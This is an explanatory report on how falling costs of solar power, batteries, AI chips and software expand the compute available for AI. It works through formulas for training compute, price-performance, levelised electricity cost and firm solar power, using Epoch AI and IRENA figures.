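# How falling costs of energy, AI chips and software expand the compute available for AI

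## What available compute is and how costs enter into it

Compute is the capacity of computers to carry out arithmetic, and it is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. Developers need it to train and run AI systems, and the leading companies rent or build data centers with hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Available compute is the part of this capacity that developers and users can use. It has grown quickly, partly because companies spend more on it every year and partly because each dollar buys more. Cheaper electricity, particularly from solar panels, could lower the cost of running the chips, and better software gets the same result from less arithmetic.

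To estimate how much compute AI will have, and how much of the growth comes from falling costs rather than larger budgets, analysts have to measure these trends separately and then combine them. Combining them takes only school mathematics, and most mistakes come from confusing different quantities that share a name.

### Operations, chips and the H100-equivalent

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the total needed to train a model. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can do each second.

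An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do many of these operations at once. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the best known. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a series called Trainium. Most of the public data on such chips comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

A chip's speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The usual formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left to shrink further. A speed quoted without its precision is close to useless, because comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 8 makes the new chip's speed advantage look about twice as large as it is at equal precision.

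Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts chips of different makes into H100-equivalents so that they can be added up. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed at 8 bits by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, rates the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or just under 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia's specification gives double that number because it assumes a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. An estimate that uses the doubled figure for one chip and the plain figure for another will be wrong by a factor of two.

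H100-equivalents, the standard unit, measure a chip's theoretical speed. Its speed in practice also depends on how fast it can read data from memory and exchange data with other chips. Both matter a great deal for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks step by step) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Measuring in H100-equivalents therefore missed a good part of the growth in capacity for agentic inference.

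The other large use is training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Developers also run many smaller experiments before committing to a big training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's split in 2025 at roughly half for research and training and half for inference, with a larger share going to research and training in 2024. Because the same chips can often do either job, a company's total capacity is a poor guide to how much compute goes into its next model.

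### Four quantities that people call compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is a stock, the total built up over several years, while the flow is what buyers add in a given quarter. The two can grow at different rates. In 2025 the stock tripled, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. The sales figures don't deduct chips that owners have retired, but this probably matters little because so much of the stock is recent.

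Available compute corresponds to the chips that are running, not all those sold. A chip that a customer has received still needs a rack, a network, cooling and a power supply. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Chip sellers may also book a sale before the data center has the hardware. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming a delay. With a delay of one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025; with two quarters, about 12 million. That means between a fifth and two fifths of the capacity sold was not yet running. The range depends on the assumed delay because nobody has counted the running chips directly.

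News reports favor **the largest single site** as a measure of available compute. As of November 2026, the largest in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* was Colossus 2, a Memphis data center owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The computing power of all chips sold per quarter has doubled more slowly, every nine months. Companies have been concentrating chips in fewer, larger sites, so a forecaster who used the largest site's growth to estimate the growth of total compute would overestimate it.

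**The compute in one training run.** This is an amount of work, so it comes in FLOP:

> Training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the rated capacity that does useful work. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though developers disclose little about recent models and a larger run may well have taken place since. A single H100 at its full 8-bit speed would need about 8,000 years for that run. To take round numbers for illustration, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need 73 days. Training compute can also rise without any new chips, because a developer can let a run go on for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models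 has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports 4.1-fold growth a year since 2010 for the most notable models. Both figures measure the compute used to train individual models, not the world's supply of compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Adding the chips that cloud companies own to the chips that AI developers use therefore counts many chips twice.

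### Two formulas

The first formula gives the amount of new capacity that a budget buys:

> Compute bought = spending × price-performance

Price-performance is rated speed per dollar of purchase price. Epoch AI uses a price of $26,000 for an H100 in 2025, or about 76 billion operations per second per dollar. A billion dollars would buy roughly 38,000 of these chips, without the servers, cables and buildings they need. An estimate that starts from a company's total investment must therefore subtract the cost of those items before applying the formula.

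Electricity does not appear in this formula at all. It enters through the second one, which gives the cost of running the machines:

> Cost per useful operation = (yearly equipment cost + yearly electricity cost + other yearly costs) ÷ (operations usefully done in the year)

The yearly equipment cost is the purchase price spread over the machine's life, plus interest on the money tied up. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes the method of the economist William Nordhaus, who charged 10% a year for interest and 10% for loss of value and assumed that a computer works 2,000 hours a year. For a $26,000 chip, those two charges come to $5,200 in the first year. AI chips probably lose value faster than that, since a leading design typically stops being used to train frontier models about four years after its release. They also work far more than 2,000 hours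 a year. A machine that runs for all 8,760 hours of the year spreads its fixed costs over more than four times as many operations as it would in 2,000 hours, so higher utilisation lowers the cost per operation even without a better chip.

The costs of equipment, electricity and everything else add up, so making one of them cheaper can reduce the total by no more than that cost's share. Suppose, with invented figures, that some computing costs $100, of which $80 is for equipment, $10 for electricity and $10 for everything else. If electricity becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to $91, and the same budget buys about 10% more computing. If equipment becomes ten times cheaper instead, the total falls to $28, and the same budget buys about three and a half times as much computing.

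Better software lowers the whole bill, electricity and equipment alike, by reducing the computation needed to reach a fixed result. This reduction is called algorithmic efficiency. A method that needs half the operations halves the bill, which in the example falls from $100 to $50, or from $91 to $45.50. Gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply the gains from hardware, and forecasters often combine the two as effective compute, which is physical computation times the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Doubling effective compute through software requires no additional chips or power.

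### Converting and combining growth rates

Sources give growth as a yearly percentage, as a yearly factor, as a doubling time or in orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten. To turn a yearly growth rate *g* into a doubling time, divide the natural logarithm of 2 by the natural logarithm of 1 + *g*:

> Doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, it doubles about every 1.7 years (ln 2 / ln 1.49 = 0.693 / 0.399). Dividing 100% by 49% would give about two years, which is too long because it ignores compounding.

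| Trend, from Epoch AI's data | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 months | 0.52 |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |

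The amount of compute bought is spending on chips multiplied by price-performance, so its growth factor is the product of theirs. Epoch AI notes that large cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. Price-performance has grown by 45% a year before adjustment for inflation, which matches the spending figure because that isn't adjusted either. If spending on chips has risen as fast as total investment, compute has grown by a factor of 1.70 × 1.45, or 2.47, a year, very near the 2.5 in the table. This is growth of 147% a year, not the 115% found by adding the two percentages.

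Taking base-10 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the growth can be divided between its two causes. Bigger budgets multiplied compute by 1.70 a year, or 0.23 orders of magnitude, and cheaper computing multiplied it by 1.45, or 0.16. Cheaper computing therefore supplied about 41% of the total of 0.39. That share is sensitive to the estimate of chip improvement, and falls to a third with the older figure of about 30% a year that Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter used.

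### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most forecasts of falling technology costs rely on two regularities. One is Moore's law, which began as a remark by the chip engineer Gordon Moore in 1965. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months, or grows by 41% to 59% a year. The law covers only the number of transistors, and speed and price don't have to follow it. Coyle and Hampton found that the speed of ordinary processors rose about a hundredfold after 2000, more slowly than Moore's law in every period they looked at. Until about 2004, engineers could pack more transistors onto a chip without raising its power consumption. After that, heat kept clock speeds from rising, and designers began putting several processors side by side. The 49% a year for AI chips happens to fall within Moore's range, but it depends on prices and profit margins as well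 as transistors.

Wright's law ties cost to experience instead of the calendar. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, described it for aircraft production in 1936. In its usual form,

> C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

where *x* is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, C₁ is the cost of the first, and *b* sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and the percentage drop, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. Take a learning rate of 20%, for which *b* is about 0.32, and a product that costs $100 when its makers have turned out 1,000 units. At 2,000 units it costs $80, at 4,000 it costs $64 and at 8,000 about $51. The first of these steps takes 1,000 extra units and the last takes 4,000.

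The two laws are hard to tell apart as long as production grows steadily. If cumulative production doubles every 18 months, costs fall by about 14% a year at a 20% learning rate, and a law based on time could describe the same steady decline. The laws' predictions differ when growth slows. If doubling takes three years instead, Wright's law predicts a decline of only about 7% a year. Solar forecasters mostly use Wright's law, and a forecaster who extends a cost curve by date alone is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that purchases will keep growing at the same rate. Wright's law also complicates the first formula, because more spending now would improve price-performance later.

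### The argument that the cost declines compound

Nordhaus and his successors studied the price of computation by itself. The broader claim is that energy, chips and software are all getting cheaper and will together make machine intelligence abundant. Karlsson's *Notes on energy and intelligence becoming cheaper* discusses the falling costs of both energy and intelligence, and a feedback between these declines and AI. Progress in chips and software demands ever more human labor, which AI systems might come to supply.

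The best-known version of the case comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *Three Observations*, he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, compared with a doubling every 18 months under Moore's law. As evidence, he cited a 150-fold drop in the price per token (a word or piece of a word) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Cheaper chips can explain very little of that drop, because Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar bought rose by only 6% a year over almost exactly the same period. Nearly all of the drop must have come from smaller or more efficient models, better use of the hardware and OpenAI's pricing decisions.

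In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman went further and predicted that the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity" as the production of data centers becomes automated. The second formula shows that electricity can dominate the bill only if equipment and other costs shrink to almost nothing. In the invented example, making equipment ten times cheaper raises electricity's share from 10% to 36%, which is still some way from convergence. The prediction is therefore mainly about automated construction. If it came true, cheap solar power would matter much more than it does while chips are expensive.

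The amount of energy available can matter as well as its price. If a site has no power, its chips sit idle whatever a kilowatt-hour costs elsewhere. An added gigawatt can then be worth far more than a saving on the electricity bill. In an interview with the engineer Casey Handmer about solar power and AI, Dwarkesh Patel called energy a key input in the AI race and imagined China restricting exports of solar panels and batteries as the United States restricts exports of chips.

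The compounding argument holds only if buyers spend what they save on more computing, as they have so far, and every other input, from memory chips to grid connections, keeps up. The gains must also be separate, so that an improvement in number precision, for example, is not counted as both better hardware and better software. Finally, lower costs have to reach the people who pay for compute. In the first months of 2026 they did not. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% as demand from OpenAI and Anthropic outpaced supply.

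## Turn falling solar prices into the price of steady electricity

Solar panels are now so cheap that they make up less than half the cost of a solar plant, and the plant produces nothing at night. An AI data center that runs around the clock therefore gets only part of the benefit when panel prices fall. To find out how much, one can follow the price through five stages: the panel (or module), the finished plant, the levelised cost of its electricity, the storage or backup needed for firm power, and delivery to the site.

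### From the module to the finished plant

Manufacturers price solar modules per watt of output in strong standard sunlight. In the mid-1970s a watt cost on the order of $100 in today's money. Richard Swanson, the founder of the US solar company SunPower, observed that the price drops by about 20% each time cumulative shipments double. This pattern, known as Swanson's law, is a case of Wright's law. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports 511 gigawatts (GW) of new solar capacity in 2025 and 2,393 GW worldwide at the end of that year. The data come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which keeps a database of actual projects. If the industry keeps adding 511 GW a year, the next doubling will take 4.7 years, and Swanson's law implies that prices will fall by just under 5% a year.

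Actual prices have moved much less smoothly. Module prices fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024. At 20% per doubling of capacity, that drop would take almost five doublings, but the world's solar capacity didn't double even once in those years. Dardour and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to Chinese manufacturers, who had built so many factories that they sold modules close to, and sometimes below, the cost of production. Part of such a drop can reverse once the surplus is gone.

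There are signs that this has begun. In Europe the price of high-efficiency modules fell another 24% in 2025, to 15 cents a watt, while the price of bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides and lead the market, fell only 4%, to 27 cents. Dardour and colleagues report increases of 5% to 14% in every category for the first quarter of 2026, although their figure for bifacial modules fell to 25 cents. In April 2026 China stopped refunding its 9% value-added tax on exported modules, which raised prices abroad. Silver, aluminum and copper had also become more expensive.

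Modules and inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current, account for about 35% of a large plant's cost on average. The rest goes to frames, cables, grid connection, labor, permits, design and the developer's margin. Because these other costs make up most of the total, the average installed cost fell by only 26% between 2022 and 2024, from $954 to $708 per kilowatt (kW), while module prices fell by two thirds. The installed cost fell another 6% in 2025, to $667.

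US developers' average installed cost rose 9% in 2025, to $1,180 per kW, compared with $533 in China. Dardour and colleagues attribute the increase to import tariffs and pressure on supply chains.

### The levelised cost and its limits

The levelised cost of electricity turns the cost of a plant into a cost per unit of output:

> Levelised cost = (construction cost × yearly capital charge + yearly upkeep + yearly fuel) ÷ yearly output

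The yearly capital charge is the fixed payment that would pay off the construction cost with interest. At 5% over 20 years, it is 8.0% of that cost. In a separate study of round-the-clock renewable power, IRENA (2026) applied these terms to a hypothetical solar plant in Las Vegas. The plant costs $978 per kW to build and 2% of that each year to maintain, so the capital charge and upkeep total about $98 a year per kilowatt of panels. Each kilowatt produces roughly 2,250 kilowatt-hours a year, equal to running at full output for 26% of the year, so the electricity costs about $43.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours).

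The world average levelised cost of solar electricity fell from $408 per MWh in 2010 to $44 in 2025. It had already reached $50 by 2022 and has stayed at $43 or $44 since. Module prices fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, but this cost fell by only 14%. In 2025 construction got cheaper again, but the levelised cost didn't fall because Chinese projects paid more for capital and new plants produced less electricity per kilowatt of capacity.

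In the United States, by contrast, construction costs rose, but cheaper financing cut the levelised cost by 11%, to $62. The investment bank Lazard put US solar at $38 to $78 in 2025, according to PV Tech, so the choice of site and financing can matter more than several years of improvement in panels.

A levelised cost counts a megawatt-hour at noon the same as one at midnight, even though their market prices differ. IRENA notes that solar plants in Germany earn only about half the average wholesale price because they all sell in the same sunny hours. Buyers there pay 30% to 40% more under contracts for solar with batteries than for solar alone. The levelised cost also leaves out transmission lines and reserve capacity. It is a calculated cost, while a contract price also depends on demand.

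### Battery prices

Storage prices fell steeply until 2025 and then rose. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) put packs for stationary storage at $70 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, 45% less than a year earlier. The firm's next survey found that prices had risen 23% for stationary storage packs, to $89, and 5% for all packs, to $117, according to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (2026). BloombergNEF had expected average pack prices to fall again in 2026, but demand for storage soared. In North America, where tariffs and a shift to local production added to the cost, the average for all packs rose 16%, to $145.

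The 5% increase is adjusted for inflation, according to TGRT Haber's *Batarya fiyatlarında dört yıl sonra bir ilk! Düşüş dönemi sona erdi* (2026). Without that adjustment, the rise from $108 to $117 is 8%. The article also reports that BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. They may already be falling. In IT之家's *BNEF：2026 年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026), a BloombergNEF analyst describes a peak early in 2026 followed by a decline.

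Besides the pack, an installed battery needs power electronics, a transformer and construction work. Dardour and colleagues estimate that a complete four-hour system cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down almost 30% in a year and 95% since 2010. In China it cost less than $70.

### A constant load in Las Vegas

The Las Vegas plant has 100 megawatts (MW) of panels with an average output of 25.7 MW. IRENA used an optimisation model to find the cheapest way of turning this into a constant 25.7 MW. To cover 95% of the year's demand, the model added 62 MW of panels and 592 MWh of batteries, enough to carry the load for 23 hours. IRENA assumes that a US battery costs $192 per kilowatt-hour on its own and 30% less, or about $134, when it shares the solar plant's grid connection and construction crew. With those inputs one can reproduce the result by hand:

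> Panels: 162 MW × $978 per kW = $158 million
>
> Batteries: 592 MWh × $134 per kWh = $80 million
>
> Yearly cost, with upkeep: 10.0% of $158 million + 10.5% of $80 million = $24.2 million
>
> Electricity delivered: 95% of 225,000 MWh = 214,000 MWh
>
> Cost of firm power: $24.2 million ÷ 214,000 MWh = $113 per MWh

Firm power therefore costs about two and a half times as much as electricity the same plant supplies only when the sun shines. The extra panels add $29 and the batteries add $40.

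The $113 figure is sensitive to its inputs. IRENA assumed $978 per kW for US solar, but US projects cost $1,180 in 2025, which raises the figure for the same design to $129. Borrowing at 7.5% instead of 5% would raise the original $113 to $133. The 2026 increase in storage pack prices adds about $5.

A 30% US investment tax credit on the panels and batteries would take about $27 off the $113. According to IRENA, the solar part of a combined project can qualify through 2030 and the storage part through 2035, provided the components don't come from "foreign entities of concern", a category that covers many Chinese suppliers. But under the 2025 tax law, solar projects that begin construction after early July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Because the storage credit lasts longer, it makes adding batteries to a solar plant more attractive. Uncertainty about tariffs and the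 rules on Chinese parts has stalled some corporate purchases.

### Why the last few percent cost most

For the same plant, covering 80% of demand costs an average of less than $80 per MWh, and covering about 93% costs roughly $100. The additional electricity costs much more than the average. Going from 80% to 95% adds about $10 million a year and delivers some 34,000 MWh more, at around $290 per MWh. Going from 93% to 95% costs roughly $700 per additional MWh.

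The cost that storage adds to each MWh depends on how often the battery is used. At IRENA's prices, one kilowatt-hour of storage costs about $14 a year to own. If it charges every day and discharges every night, that $14 is spread over 365 kilowatt-hours, which adds about $39 per MWh. A battery needed only during the ten cloudiest spells of the year adds about $1,400 per MWh, because the same $14 covers only ten kilowatt-hours. Extra panels help up to a point, since they still produce some electricity under cloud, but most of their output on sunny days is wasted. IRENA found that the length and severity of the worst cloudy spells affect the cost of firm solar far more than a site's average sunshine does. Its model used only 2019 weather, so a cloudier year would leave more gaps in supply.

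Few designers would use batteries to supply the last 5%. That shortfall equals about 18 days of full load a year, and a data center that can't shut down for that long also needs a generator or a grid connection. Suppose backup engines cost $1,000 per kW and burn $40 of gas per MWh they generate. Because they must be able to carry the whole load, the engines add about $9 to each MWh the site uses over the year, and their fuel adds another $2. Uninterrupted power then costs about $119 per MWh with IRENA's solar price, or $133 with the actual US price.

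The same arithmetic shows how much a fall in module prices would lower the price of the data center's electricity. The table assumes that modules make up $300 of the $1,180 per kW and that their price halves.

| Stage | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, per kW | $300 | $150 | 50% |
| Finished plant, per kW | $1,180 | $1,030 | 13% |
| Solar electricity when the sun shines, per MWh | $52 | $46 | 13% |
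| Firm power, 95% of demand, per MWh | $129 | $117 | 9% |
| Uninterrupted power with gas backup, per MWh | $133 | $123 | 8% |

These figures are for a plant next to the data center. A site that buys solar power through the grid may not need its own batteries, but it pays for transmission and reserves, and those charges don't fall with the price of panels either. Electricity is only part of the cost of computing, so the saving per operation is smaller than 8%.

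### Off-grid designs

Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) made the best-known case for round-the-clock solar. Ember, an energy think tank, modelled 6 GW of fixed panels and 17 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries for each gigawatt of constant load. The battery is that large because winter nights in the middle latitudes last about 15 hours, according to Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365*. In Las Vegas the system gets 97% of the way to constant supply at $104 per MWh. It reaches 99% in Muscat, Oman, but only 62% in Birmingham, England. Energy Central accuses Ember of cherry-picking sunny cities. That is a fair warning against applying the $104 elsewhere, but a developer free to choose any site would also pick a sunny one. The more serious problem for a US reader is that Ember's headline comparison includes coal at $118 and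 nuclear at $182 but omits gas.

Scaled up to one gigawatt of load, IRENA's Las Vegas design needs a third more storage than Ember's and slightly more solar capacity, yet it covers a little less of the demand. The two cost estimates are therefore closer than the designs they are based on. Al Dhafra, a planned project in Abu Dhabi, has an amount of storage between the two and uses fewer panels than either.

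| Design, per GW of constant load | Panels | Batteries | Demand covered | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember, Las Vegas | 6 GW | 17 GWh | 97% | $104 |
| IRENA, Las Vegas | 6.3 GW | 23 GWh | 95% | $113 |
| Al Dhafra, as IRENA estimates it | 5.2 GW | 19 GWh | constant 1 GW planned | about $70 |

Cheaper equipment explains much of Al Dhafra's advantage. IRENA estimates $54 to $82 per MWh for the sunniest regions outside the United States, and developers in recent Indian auctions offered near-continuous renewable power for less than $65.

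A late 2024 study by Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids took a more practical approach to powering AI sites by combining solar and batteries with gas generators. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, published by North American Clean Energy, appears to give the study's main results. A system that gets 90% of its energy from solar costs $23 per MWh more than gas alone, while one that gets 44% from solar costs nearly the same as gas. Stopping at 90% avoids the most expensive batteries. The study also estimated that a large solar microgrid could be running in around two years, though the steps it lists (one to two years for land and permits, then one to two for construction) add up to two to four.

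*Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes to avoid using gas by storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns. The hydrogen would cover the seasonal shortfall, because batteries are too expensive for that purpose.

Casey Handmer, the engineer Patel interviewed, argues for leaving the grid altogether. He estimates that a 1 GW data center would cost about $60 billion, including its solar and battery plant, and argues that panels and batteries take about as long to obtain and permit as servers and racks. At IRENA's prices, the power plant would account for about $9 billion of the total, leaving about $50 billion for buildings and computers.

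### Gas, the grid and time to build

Gas power is cheaper than firm solar in the United States. Dardour and colleagues put electricity from a new US gas plant at around $53 per MWh, even though a turbine shortage has roughly doubled construction costs to $2,400 per kW. Firm power from the Las Vegas plant costs more than twice as much. IRENA's round-the-clock study puts US gas power at $102 and concludes that firm solar and wind at good sites cost about the same, but Dardour and colleagues report $102 as BloombergNEF's global average. In Japan, Germany and Italy, where gas power costs close to $100, solar would compete better on price if those countries were as sunny as Nevada.

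For a builder in a hurry, how soon power arrives can matter more than its price. At Handmer's $60 billion site, delaying the $50 billion of buildings and computers by a year costs $5 billion at 10% interest. Paying $113 per megawatt-hour for electricity instead of $53 costs about $500 million more a year, so a solar plant that was ready a year sooner could make up for roughly ten years of higher bills. If a gas plant could be ready first, the same calculation would favor gas.

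Sources disagree on whether solar with batteries or gas can supply power sooner. IRENA says that solar plants with batteries take one to two years once they have permits and a grid connection, while buyers of many gas turbine models wait five to seven years. But Troutman (2026) cites Gage Nelson of the project manager Turner & Townsend, who found that data center developers and energy suppliers now regard off-grid gas as the ideal short-term solution. Some of them avoid the queue for large turbines by installing smaller engines. Solar also needs a lot of land. At five acres per megawatt, a common rule of thumb, the 6.3 GW of panels serving a 1 GW load would cover about 50 square miles.

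The grid is probably cheaper than either, because it pools many power plants and customers, so nobody has to buy enough batteries for their own worst week. For this reason, IRENA treats its cost of firm solar as an upper bound. In an interview republished in thinc.blog's *Batteries Can, and Should, Power Data Centers* (2026), Jigar Shah, a former head of the US Energy Department's loan office, called connecting to the grid far more cost-effective and said going without it is popular because it feels "very macho". But the main problem with the grid is delay rather than cost. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, reports connection waits of more than eight years in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States.

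### What powers AI sites now

Most AI data centers run on grid electricity, and those that build their own supply mostly burn gas. According to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026), Goldman Sachs estimates that on-site plants could meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data center demand through 2030, with the grid supplying the rest. Axios' *Future of Energy* reports that the research firm Cleanview counted 46 US data centers planning to build 56 GW of their own power, about 30% of all planned capacity, up from close to zero a little over a year earlier. Some of the developers publicly discuss renewables, hydrogen or nuclear power, but Cleanview found from permits and equipment orders that the equipment they are installing is "almost entirely gas-powered".

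Individual sites also tend to favor gas. Latitude Media's *The White House AI power pledge* describes xAI building gas engines in Mississippi without permits. Generate Capital, a clean energy investor, cites a Texas site with an air permit for up to 7.65 GW of gas generation, alongside as much as 1.8 GW of batteries and 750 MW of solar panels. Averaged over day and night, those panels would produce about 200 MW, less than 3% of what the gas plant could. One exception is a planned Google data center in Minnesota, for which the company is assembling renewables, long-duration storage and smaller batteries.

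Cheap batteries have reached AI sites faster than cheap panels, often to support gas power. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries* reports that BloombergNEF has tracked announcements of 4.9 GW of batteries at data centers that also burn fossil fuel on site. That is about a third of the battery capacity data centers have announced for their own sites. The 4.9 GW includes batteries at Musk's Colossus complex in Memphis.

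Solar power reaches data centers through the grid and through purchase contracts. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* summarises a forecast by the International Energy Agency, which puts solar generation for US data centers at about 20 million MWh in 2025, equal to a constant 2.3 GW. The agency expects just under 100 million MWh by 2035. It also expects nuclear power to overtake solar in about 2032 and gas to stay far ahead of both for the whole decade.

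## Measure how much computing a dollar of AI chips buys

Buildings and computers would make up most of the cost of Handmer's solar-powered site, so making the computers cheaper would save far more than cutting the cost of the power plant by the same percentage. Analysts measuring how fast AI chips are getting cheaper have to decide which chips to include, how to rate their speed, which price to use, how to weight the chips, and whether to correct for inflation. Published estimates of the growth in computing per dollar range from 17% to 59% a year, largely because analysts made these decisions differently.

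### An estimate from quarterly sales

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated price-performance from the chips that companies actually bought. The study covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. For each quarter it divides the performance of all chips sold by what buyers paid for them:

> Performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

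Price times units is the spending on a chip, so the result is an average in which each chip counts in proportion to its share of spending. These are the figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 53% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 26% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
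| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| All others | 2.42 | 15% |
| Average | 2.33 | 100% |

In the first quarter of 2023 the average was 0.92, so a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much computing by the end of 2025. Growth between those two quarters averaged about 40% a year. Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to all 12 quarters and gets 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

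Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) to its Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300). Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. Existing chips barely got cheaper. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and assumes a constant price for each other chip. Once most buyers had switched, growth slowed again, to about 2% between the last two quarters of 2025.

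Three years of data contain only one full change of chip generation. A trend measured up to mid-2024 would have shown compute per dollar barely growing, while one measured from then on would have shown it doubling every year.

### Which chips to include

Restricting the study to Nvidia barely changes the trend. The same fit to the Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's quarterly table gives growth of 48% a year, although the average dollar spent on them at the end of 2025 bought 8% less computing than the average dollar spent on all chips.

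The H20 has a larger effect on the early years. Nvidia made this slowed-down version of the H100 for China to comply with US export rules. It had 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but cost nearly half as much, and it made up about 10% of all spending in 2024. Without the H20, price-performance would have grown by roughly 14% a year up to mid-2024 instead of 6%, so export rules account for part of the flat stretch. Over the full three years, the rate would rise only to 51%. Leaving the H20 out gives a better measure of what American developers get for their money.

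### How to rate a chip's speed

The number in a format's name is its length in bits, so FP32 uses 32 and FP4 uses 4. Epoch AI compares chips by total processing performance, which is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is 15.8 quadrillion bit-operations a second. At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the total is the same.

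A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits scores no higher on this measure. Counting operations in each chip's fastest format makes newer chips look much better, because they support shorter formats. Counting FP32 operations makes them look much worse, because FP32 figures usually describe a chip's ordinary arithmetic units. Chip designers have put most of their effort into the matrix units, which get their speed from shorter formats.

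The choice matters enormously over long periods. Adjusted for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016. Epoch AI calculates that it has roughly 200 times the total processing performance, and therefore about 37 times the performance per dollar. (Dividing the rounded figures gives 36.) Nvidia's ratings for the two chips allow the same comparison with other measures:

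| Measure | P100, per second | GB300, per second | Speed ratio | Ratio per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 operations | 9.3 trillion | about 80 trillion | 9 | 1.6 |
| Total processing performance | 0.3 quadrillion | 60 quadrillion | 200 | 37 |
| Operations in the fastest format | 19 trillion (FP16) | 15,000 trillion (FP4) | 800 | about 150 |

Over nine years, the computing a dollar buys has grown very little for a scientist who needs 32-bit arithmetic, but far more than 37-fold for a developer whose model runs well at 4 bits. Total processing performance is a compromise between these cases. Its 37-fold gain equals 49% a year, which matches the rate since 2023. Two chips can't establish a trend, but the match suggests that the recent rate isn't an anomaly.

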